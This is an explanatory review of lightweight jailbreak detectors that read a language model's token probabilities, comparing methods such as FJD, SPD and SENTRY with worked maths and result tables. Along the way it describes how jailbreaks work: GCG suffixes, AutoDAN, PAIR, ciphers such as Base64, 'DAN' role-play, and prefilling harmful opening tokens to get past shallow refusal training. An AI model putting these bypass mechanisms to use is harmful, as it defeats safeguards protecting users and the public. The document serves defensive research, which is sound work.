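# Detecting jailbreaks from a language model's uncertainty: lightweight defences based on token probabilities

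## Token probabilities, uncertainty and jailbreaks

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that a person has written, or a search program has optimised, to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Many defences against jailbreaks need something extra, such as a second model that checks the prompt, or several altered copies of the prompt whose answers the defender compares. Uncertainty-based defences mostly use probabilities the model already computes. Before it produces a word, a language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce, and several research groups have found that jailbreaks change these probabilities.

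Some studies find that a jailbreak makes the model less certain of its next word, others that it makes the model more certain, and others that only the pattern of change in certainty over a prompt or an answer matters. Judging between these findings requires some technical background.

### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, one run of the network (a forward pass) produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. Token $j$, with logit $l_j$, gets

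$$p_j = \frac{e^{l_j}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

The full set of probabilities is called the token distribution. The software then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, each with its own distribution.

Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, though the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Here is an invented model with only four tokens in its vocabulary, about to answer a question on resetting a router:

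| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| First | 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Sure | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| I | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

### Confidence, entropy and perplexity

First-token confidence is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. In the table, it is 0.81 at temperature 1 and 0.55 at temperature 2. It does not reflect how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

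Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and for four tokens it reaches its maximum, 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The invented model has an entropy of 0.97 bits at temperature 1 and 1.68 bits at temperature 2. (With natural logarithms the unit changes and nothing else does.)

Low confidence usually goes with high entropy, but not always. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of logits, [10, 9, 1] and [10, 8, 8], to show that temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. At temperature 1 the top token's probability is 0.73 in the first set and 0.79 in the second. At temperature 2 the order reverses, with 0.62 and 0.58. The entropies at temperature 1, calculated here from the same logits, are 0.84 bits for the first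 set and 0.96 bits for the second, so the set with the higher confidence also has the higher entropy. A detector based on confidence and one based on entropy can therefore rank the same two prompts in opposite orders of uncertainty, with no error in either.

Perplexity describes a stretch of text and not a single position. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

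Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The text's perplexity is 4, which means its tokens were on average as unexpected as a random pick from four equally likely tokens. Three gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a perplexity of 100, so a filter on prompt perplexity can catch random-looking strings. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "perplexity" for the average negative log probability, without the exponential, which ranks texts in the same order.

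Perplexity on a prompt measures how surprising the user's words are, while first-token confidence measures how predictable the first token of the model's answer is. That token can be hard to predict after a prompt in plain English and nearly certain after a garbled one.

Token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, which can differ from uncertainty about whether the model will comply. If "Sure", "Certainly" and "Of course" each have a probability of a third, the entropy is high, but there is no doubt that the model will comply. A defence based on token probabilities therefore relies on uncertainty about compliance showing up as uncertainty about wording.

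### Safety training and the ways round it

A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text (pretraining). Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain categories of request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of the prompt. Under this definition, the response need not be correct or useful.

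Five kinds of attack recur in the experiments on uncertainty:

- GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's own gradients to search for a suffix, usually unreadable, that makes an agreeable opening to the answer more probable.
- AutoDAN evolves a readable passage to go with the request, by a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines candidates.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request again and again until the target complies.
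- Cipher puts the request into a code that the target can read.
- Hand-written role-play asks the model to answer as a character without its usual limits, the best known being "DAN", for "Do Anything Now".

GCG and AutoDAN are optimised attacks, and GCG needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights.

These techniques are old by the field's standards, but they still work. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues tried 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. The most effective were role-play, GCG and prompt injection, which plants overriding instructions in the input. However, *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model and that every model was weak against at least one attack.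 A detector that catches GCG may therefore miss role-play, and results for one family of attacks should not be assumed to hold for others.

Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes to explain why jailbreaks work. In *competing objectives*, a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and continue text fluently conflict with its training to refuse. In role-play, for example, refusing would mean dropping the character that the instructions demand. In *mismatched generalisation*, the prompt is of a kind that pretraining covered but safety training did not. For example, a large model learns the Base64 text encoding from internet data, but its developers probably never trained it to refuse requests written in Base64.

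The main evidence for this account is that attacks designed around its two ideas succeed. They worked on more than 96% of the prompts Wei and colleagues evaluated, on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and on all 32 prompts in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. In one control, the researchers took an attack that dictates how the answer must begin and replaced the dictated opening with a simple greeting, and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful material. These results are reasonably good support, but they come from prompts and answers rather than the models' internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis.

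The two failure modes may affect token probabilities differently, which matters for detection. Chen and colleagues class GCG and AutoDAN as competing objectives and Cipher as mismatched generalisation, and they expect both kinds of attack to make the model less confident. With competing objectives, one part of training favours "Sure" and another favours "Sorry", so the probability would be split between them. A drop in confidence is harder to explain for mismatched generalisation. If safety training didn't cover Base64, it wouldn't make "Sorry" more likely, and any loss of confidence would have to come from the input being unusual.

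GCG complicates detection based on uncertainty. Its search minimises $-\log f(t \mid x)$, where $f(t \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives a chosen target text $t$ after the prompt $x$. The target is typically an agreeable opening. An attack that fully achieved this aim would make the model very confident about its first words, so one might expect the model to look more uncertain when an attack only half succeeds.

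### Why detectors look at the opening of an answer

A detector could use the distribution at any position. Most early detectors used the first position or the first few because researchers had found that whether the chat models of 2023 and 2024 refused or complied depended largely on how the answer began.

The main evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Forcing the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Fixing the first few words of the answer could therefore produce much of the apparent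 safety in a model without safety training.

They next measured where the safety-trained models differed from their base versions. For each harmful instruction they took a harmful answer and computed, token by token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) between the two models. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and a little algebra shows why it is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ factors as

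$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can push the whole product to zero by pushing the first factor to zero, and leave the second untouched. Anyone who gets past the first token then meets no resistance. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, starting the answer with five tokens of harmful text gave an attack success rate of 42.1%, and 40 tokens gave 57.0%. After extra training on examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, the rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%.

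Two years later, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation of why training behaves this way in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A base model can already finish a refusal once it has the beginning. They prove that if the model gives each later token of the refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the derivatives of the softmax output with respect to the logits are tiny (the squared norm of the matrix of derivatives is below $2\epsilon$), so those positions contribute almost nothing to learning and the updates concentrate on the opening words. The proof is idealised, because real models meet its assumption only loosely. In their measurements, the probability of the next token rises steeply after the first positions and then levels off, and they count values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text.

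Detector designs followed the same logic. Chen and colleagues read one position, while Candogan and colleagues read five because they expected the prompt's influence to be strongest early in the answer. They kept the 50 most probable tokens at each of the five positions.

Shallow alignment persists. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of harmful text at the start of an answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the network's internal values for harmful and benign conversations overlapped right after the prompt. Later in the answer, the two groups separated when the researchers re-inserted the marker that opens the model's turn and read the values there. Simple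 classifiers trained on those values exceeded 99.5% accuracy across model families. The overlap appears in a two-dimensional plot of one layer, so it doesn't prove that the first token's probabilities carry no signal, but it suggests that detectors that look only at the opening miss the clearest evidence of harm.

Reasoning models are a bigger problem for the original rationale because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. In all four models they studied, fixing the chain removed much of the variation in whether the model refused. Among prompts where the choice of chain strongly affected refusal, the first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while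 in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was determined gradually. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal signal of refusal stays strong through most of the reasoning and then drops sharply in the last few tokens. It is also unclear which token a "first-token" detector should read in a reasoning model.

Training methods have also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety, both judged on the finished output. The model can answer in full, give a safe high-level answer, or refuse and suggest alternatives. Such a model may open cooperatively and still give a safe reply, which weakens the link between the first token and whether the reply is safe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models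 as shallow, but it trains a model to write an assessment before an explicit decision token. The divergence from the model before this training then peaks around that token instead of at the start.

There is a strong case for reading the first few tokens in chat models of the Llama 2 generation, on which much of the detection work was done, but that case has to be made again for newer models.

### How the experiments keep score

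Suppose a detector gives four attacks suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign prompts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If it flags every prompt that scores above 0.5, it catches three of the four attacks (a true positive rate of 75%) but also flags one of the five benign prompts (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four attacks but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

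AUROC, which many papers call AUC, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Here the attack scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the score would give 0.15, which means the detector still separates the groups but usually scores attacks lower than benign prompts. Reversing a score like that fixes the problem if all attacks shift it in the same direction, but not if some raise it and others lower it.

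Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. If three of the four attacks would work on the undefended model, including the one that scored 0.3, the rate is 75% without the detector. With the threshold at 0.5, the rate falls to 25% because only the attack that scored 0.3 gets through.

Attack success rates are less reliable than they look, because they depend on how someone decides which responses are harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges over the same 1,040 GCG responses from two Llama models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and another Llama 3, while a human annotator found little difference. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted, because a request tried ten times has more chances to succeed than one tried once.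 Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a percentage counts single answers or requests with at least one success. Shared benchmarks help somewhat. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, fixed a set of 100 behaviours, along with the prompt formats and scoring functions.

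The choice of judge also affects detector evaluations that don't report an attack success rate. Candogan and colleagues built their test set only from attacks that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, had judged successful. Their true positive rate is the share of these attacks that the detector caught, and another judge would have selected a somewhat different set.

### What "lightweight" claims

A defence is usually called lightweight if it doesn't retrain the language model, runs few or no extra forward passes, and needs no second model. Heavier defences send several altered copies of each prompt through the model, or have another model examine the prompt or the answer.

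Not all three claims apply fully to every method called "lightweight" or something similar. The "almost free" detector of Chen and colleagues comes closest. It adds a short instruction to the prompt, applies a temperature and uses the first token's confidence from a pass the model would have run anyway. Candogan and colleagues also need just one pass, but they train a small classifier on the probabilities, using 600 labelled prompts for Llama 2. *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses "lightweight" to mean that the method needs no auxiliary model and no additional data collection or training. However, its uncertainty score comes from comparing the model's outputs on several perturbed versions of the prompt, and each output takes extra computation.

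## First view: jailbreaks make the model hesitate over its first words

A safety-trained chat model gives most of the probability to one or two openings when asked for a steak recipe, and to the start of a refusal when asked outright for bomb-making instructions. According to the first view, a jailbreak spreads the probability more evenly between competing openings. For example, after a jailbreak, a model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.50 and "I", as in "I cannot", a probability of 0.40. The model complies, but its confidence in the first token is about half of what it would be after an innocent question or a blunt harmful one.

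An attacker has little reason to keep searching once compliance is more likely than refusal, so a successful jailbreak may leave the two almost equally likely, which would make the model hesitate. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models pushed into harmful answers still gave refusals a high probability. They also suggest two other causes. The attack text may draw the model's attention (the weight the network puts on each part of its input) away from everything else, or the prompt may be unlike the training data. If the hesitation comes from a conflict with refusal training, it should fade in a model that has had little such training, whereas strange text could make any model hesitate.

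The clearest support for this view comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with heavy safety training. Chen and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its first token, using a tuned temperature, and treated low confidence as a sign of a jailbreak. This score achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on GCG, 0.96 on Cipher, 0.95 on PAIR, 0.92 on hand-written jailbreaks and 0.89 on AutoDAN. It did much worse on Vicuna and Guanaco, two other families of open chat models, where confidence was sometimes higher on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. Their full method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), therefore adds an instruction to the prompt.

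### One token, with help from an instruction

FJD puts a short, encouraging sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." in front of the user's prompt. The model processes the two together, and the detector reads the first-token confidence at a temperature $\tau$:

$$P_{1,\tau} = \max_j \; \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_1(x_{ai} \oplus x_q)}{\tau}\right)_j$$

Here $x_q$ is the user's prompt, $x_{ai}$ is the added instruction, $\oplus$ joins them and $f_1$ gives the logits at the first position. If $P_{1,\tau}$ falls below a threshold, the detector flags the prompt. Otherwise the model continues its answer.

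The instruction is supposed to raise the model's confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues argue that a jailbreak takes up so much of the model's attention that an extra sentence has little effect. To check this, they measured how much the instruction contributed to the first token on Vicuna 7B, correcting for prompt length, and found that it contributed more for benign prompts.

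Temperature is there for models that are very confident about everything. To see how it can help, write the confidence in terms of how far each rival's logit lies below the top one:

$$P_{1,\tau} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(l_{\text{top}} - l_j)/\tau}}$$

In the earlier example, the logits [10, 9, 1] have one alternative just 1 below the top token and another 9 below it, while [10, 8, 8] has two alternatives that are each 2 below.

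| Logits | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [10, 9, 1] | $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-9}) = 0.73$ | $1/(1 + e^{-0.5} + e^{-4.5}) = 0.62$ |
| [10, 8, 8] | $1/(1 + 2e^{-2}) = 0.79$ | $1/(1 + 2e^{-1}) = 0.58$ |

Doubling the temperature raises the close rival's term from 0.37 to 0.61, and raises the terms of the two middling rivals from 0.14 to 0.37 each. Above a temperature of about 1.45, [10, 8, 8] gives a less confident prediction than [10, 9, 1]. If [10, 8, 8] came from a jailbreak and [10, 9, 1] from a benign prompt, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would classify both correctly at temperature 2, while no threshold would do so at temperature 1. Chen and colleagues report that jailbreaks do tend to leave the rival tokens more evenly matched.

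They tested FJD on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The attacks used harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful behaviours, and included 28 hand-written jailbreaks as well as the automated methods. The benign prompts came from PureDove (conversations between people and GPT-4), Open-Platypus (reasoning problems) and SuperGLUE (language-understanding tasks). They compared FJD with a filter on prompt perplexity; with SmoothLLM, which compares the answers to several altered copies of the prompt; and with GradSafe, which examines the gradients a prompt produces when paired with a compliant answer. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC on Llama 2 7B and then on Vicuna 7B.

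| Attack | FJD | GradSafe | SmoothLLM | Prompt perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1.00 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.75 |
| PAIR | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.27 / 0.32 |
| Cipher | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
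| Hand-written, mismatched generalisation | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

FJD beat the three competitors on all six models against Cipher and on five of the six against AutoDAN. The exception was Guanaco 13B, where it scored 0.75 and the perplexity filter 0.77. FJD is weaker against GCG, where it scored 0.73 and the perplexity filter 0.99. Chen and colleagues describe FJD as slightly behind there, which understates the gap. The perplexity filter is useless against Cipher in this form, because Cipher's fixed format makes its prompts less surprising than ordinary ones.

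A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. At the operating points reported for AutoDAN, FJD caught 93% of attacks on Llama 2 7B and wrongly flagged 13% of benign prompts. On Vicuna 7B it caught 68% and flagged 23%. FJD also detected attacks transferred from other models to two newer targets, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on Llama 3 8B and 0.94 to 0.96 on GPT-3.5.

Most of FJD's advantage over plain first-token confidence comes from the instruction. Chen and colleagues switched its two parts on and off separately on the 7B models:

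| Parts in use | AutoDAN: Llama 2 | AutoDAN: Vicuna | AutoDAN: Guanaco | Cipher: Llama 2 | Cipher: Vicuna | Cipher: Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Temperature only | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Instruction only | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Once the instruction is in place, temperature adds between 0.01 and 0.05. For Llama 2, the instruction widens an existing gap in confidence between benign prompts and jailbreaks, as the explanation predicts. But on Vicuna without the instruction, AutoDAN attacks produced higher confidence than benign prompts, contrary to the explanation. FJD's results on Vicuna are therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks naturally make a model hesitate, and better evidence that an added sentence changes the model's confidence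 differently for benign prompts and jailbreaks.

The exact wording seems to matter less. Four other instructions gave AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 on AutoDAN with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.89 without an instruction. Two of the four mention safety, which might have helped by nudging the model towards refusal, but "Let's think step by step" did about as well as the better of those two. It is harder to tell for Cipher, because the paper gives two figures for the score without an instruction, 0.93 and 0.96, and most of the alternatives score between or close to them.

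The added sentence also changes the answers users receive, since the model responds to the modified prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another model judges answers to ordinary requests, the win rate rose from 9.4 to 19.6. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar benchmark, the score fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that FJD does little harm to benign answers and may even improve them, but the doubled win rate shows that the added sentence has a real effect on those answers.

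### Tuning the temperature, learning the instruction

FJD trains no classifier, but it still uses jailbreaks to choose its temperature. Chen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 on training data that contained both attacks and benign prompts, and kept the best one for each model. With the instruction in place, these were 1.25 for Llama 2 7B, 1.98 for Llama 2 13B, 1.47 for Vicuna 7B, 0.35 for Vicuna 13B, 1.24 for Guanaco 7B and 0.79 for Guanaco 13B.

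The reason for using temperature, the argument about evenly matched rivals, supports values above 1, but two of the six are below 1. The 1.98 is so close to the end of the search range that the real optimum might lie beyond it. Temperature seems to be more a setting to tune for each model than a correction for one known kind of overconfidence.

Tuning the temperature needs little attack data, at least on Llama 2 7B. The best temperature was 1.18 when 10% of the data was used for tuning and 1.25 when 50% was used. Tuning on AutoDAN, Cipher or GCG alone gave values between 1.18 and 1.37. These changes altered the AUROC by less than 0.01 on each of the four test attacks.

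"Hesitation" can also overstate what FJD detects. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the first-token confidence was 0.9999777 for a benign prompt and 0.9999807 for an AutoDAN prompt. Raising the temperature to 1.25 gave the benign prompt the higher confidence, as FJD requires, at 0.9998197 against 0.9998046. The model is almost certain of its first token in both cases. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so a gap in the fifth decimal place counts as much as a gap of 0.5, but a working detector would need a threshold that fits inside that gap. This pair was chosen to show the order changing, and other pairs may be much further apart.

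A variant, FJD-LI, learns the instruction from data. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. FJD-LI starts from the embeddings of a written instruction and adjusts them without changing the model. For benign prompts, the training pushes the first-token distribution towards complete certainty about the token that was already most likely. For jailbreaks, it pushes the distribution towards equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. The learned embeddings need not correspond to any readable sentence.

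Chen and colleagues trained FJD-LI on half of their GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.99 for GCG and from 0.80 to nearly 1.00 for AutoDAN. It rose less for attacks outside the training set, from 0.86 to 0.93 for Cipher and from 0.80 to 0.86 for hand-written jailbreaks. FJD-LI is the better detector, but its results are weaker evidence for the first view because its training creates the uncertainty it then measures.

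### The shape of the distribution

Single Pass Detection (SPD), developed by Candogan and colleagues, uses far more of the token distribution than first-token confidence does. They began by comparing 1,000 randomly selected benign and attack prompts, and found that the attacks produced higher entropy at the first token. One or two candidate tokens usually had most of the probability after a benign prompt, while the probability was spread across more candidates after an attack.

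For the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions, SPD records the negative logarithm of the probability:

$$h_i = -\log\big(\text{softmax}(l_i)\big)_{\text{top } 50}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9, so the logarithm keeps differences among unlikely tokens visible. The softmax is computed over the whole vocabulary before the 50 tokens are selected, so their probabilities need not add up to one. The detector receives 250 numbers for each prompt, without the identities of the tokens they belong to.

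A support vector machine then classifies the prompts. It treats each prompt as a point in 250 dimensions and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two labelled groups. Candogan and colleagues use a version that allows curved boundaries. They chose it over nearest neighbours and XGBoost, which both caught more attacks on Vicuna but flagged more benign prompts.

Candogan and colleagues also sketch why optimised attacks might change the model's first-token logits. Suppose an attack tries to make the first token "Sure" by minimising $-\log p_{\text{Sure}}$. The derivative of this loss is $p_{\text{Sure}} - 1$ with respect to the logit of "Sure", which is negative, and $p_t$ with respect to the logit of any other token $t$, which is positive. Reducing the loss therefore raises the logit of "Sure" and lowers all the others. That fits the generally lower logits they saw after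 attacks, but not the higher entropy, since an attack that fully succeeds at this should make the model more certain. An attacker also changes the prompt and can't set logits directly. They present the sketch as motivation, not as a proof, and the higher entropy is best treated as an unexplained observation.

A control experiment by Candogan and colleagues gives the first view stronger support. GCG and AutoDAN try to make the answer begin with "Sure, here is", so a detector might just learn to recognise agreeable openings. To test this, the researchers told Vicuna to begin its answers to benign questions with those words, which it did 96.5% of the time. With this instruction, the false positive rate of a detector trained without such prompts fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. This drop would be expected if the detector responds to competition between possible openings rather than to agreement itself.

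SPD works on several models, though with quite different error rates:

| Model | Attacks in training | Attacks in test | Attacks detected | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 200 | 1,100 | 99.8% | below 0.3% |
| Llama 3 | 34 | 70 | 94% | 2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 590 | 875 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 195 | 250 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 40 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 180 | 500 | 91.2% | 13.3% |

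The benign prompts came from AlpacaEval, which contains everyday requests, and QNLI, a set of factual questions. For the GPT models, OpenAI's interface supplied only the five most probable tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead of five. With the same restriction, detection fell to 78.9% on Vicuna but stayed at 100% on Llama 2. The "single pass" in the method's name means one run of the model on one prompt, which still generates a 25-token opening one token at a time.

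The averages obscure SPD's weaker results on some attacks. On Vicuna, it caught 99% of GCG attacks but only 79% of PAIR attacks. On GPT-4, it caught all 25 AutoDAN attacks but only nine of 15 GCG attacks, though these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

On Llama 2, SPD's main advantage over SmoothLLM is that it needs less computation. One version of SmoothLLM caught 99.75% of GCG and 93% of AutoDAN attacks on that model, but it also flagged 58% of the benign prompts from AlpacaEval and 91% of those from QNLI. Most of these false alarms seem to have come from the rule for spotting refusals, which searched the answers for phrases such as "Sorry". When Candogan and colleagues replaced the rule with Llama Guard, the same version caught 99.75% of GCG and 97% of AutoDAN attacks and flagged no benign prompts. On Vicuna, SPD remains more accurate, since SmoothLLM still caught only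 24% of the AutoDAN attacks, against 96% for SPD.

A more serious problem appears when the training and test attacks differ. Candogan and colleagues trained SPD on one type of attack at a time on Vicuna and tested it on others, including PAP, which wraps a request in persuasive arguments:

| Trained on | GCG detected | AutoDAN detected | PAIR detected | PAP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 36.0% |
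| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 34.0% | 13.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

They conclude that the detector needs training examples from the same family as the attack it must detect, but not of that exact attack. For example, PAIR and PAP both use a language model to write the prompt, and training on one is enough to catch the other.

The zeros also count against the simplest form of the first view. If every jailbreak just spread probability over more openings, a detector trained on GCG should recognise some AutoDAN prompts, but it recognised none. The view could still be right, because a classifier with a curved boundary can fit the training examples so tightly that it misses an attack that shifts the probabilities further in the same direction. SPD's high scores show that attacks and benign prompts have different distributions, but not that attacks always make the model more uncertain.

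SPD can also mistake new kinds of benign prompt for jailbreaks. On a coding dataset absent from its training data, it flagged 67.6% of prompts on Vicuna and 0.2% on Llama 2. Adding 200 examples from each of two new benign datasets to the training data reduced the Vicuna figure to 8.6%.

### Ten tokens and three kinds of prompt

Neither set of experiments so far separates the effect of a jailbreak from the effect of a harmful request. If harmful topics made models uncertain by themselves, a detector could score well without responding to the jailbreak. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, therefore compare benign prompts, plainly harmful prompts, and harmful prompts inside a jailbreak. They expect low uncertainty for the first two groups, because the model has a well-practised response to each, and high uncertainty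 for successful jailbreaks.

Their detector, SENTRY, uses a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers designed for spotting made-up answers to questions. The model writes ten tokens, and the score averages how improbable they were, giving more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. To find the weight of token $x_i$ in sentence $s$, SENTRY deletes it and measures how similar the sentence remains:

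$$R(x_i) = 1 - \left|g(s,\, s \setminus \{x_i\})\right|, \qquad \tilde{R}(x_i) = \frac{R(x_i)}{\sum_j R(x_j)}$$

The similarity function $g$ compares the average word vectors of the two versions, where a word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. The score for an answer $x$ to a prompt $y$ is then

$$\text{TokenSAR}(x, y) = -\sum_i \tilde{R}(x_i)\, \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

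For an invented three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 1.03. With equal weights it would be 0.65. The weighted score is higher because the third token is the least probable and has the largest weight.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this a weighted token entropy, but it uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, not how the rest of the probability is spread over other tokens. Since they always have the model write its most probable token, that probability is the model's confidence at each position. SENTRY is therefore closely related to FJD, but uses ten weighted positions instead of one.

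The experiments began with 250 tokens, and ten gave almost the same separation on Llama 3 8B. The score itself might work with fewer than ten, but the method of labelling the answers would not, because it searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

They ran 50 prompts of each kind through eight models. The table gives the average TokenSAR of the middle half of each group and the share of jailbreaks that got an answer without a refusal phrase.

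| Model | Benign | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
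| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

In the first six rows, the scores for jailbreaks differ widely from those for benign and plainly harmful prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the scores correspond to a typical token probability of about 0.86 after a benign prompt, 0.89 after a plainly harmful one and 0.64 after a jailbreak. A harmful topic alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. Falcon3 is also consistent with the first view, because it refused every jailbreak and we would not expect a model to hesitate when it refuses. These results are the best evidence for the first view in models newer than Llama 2.

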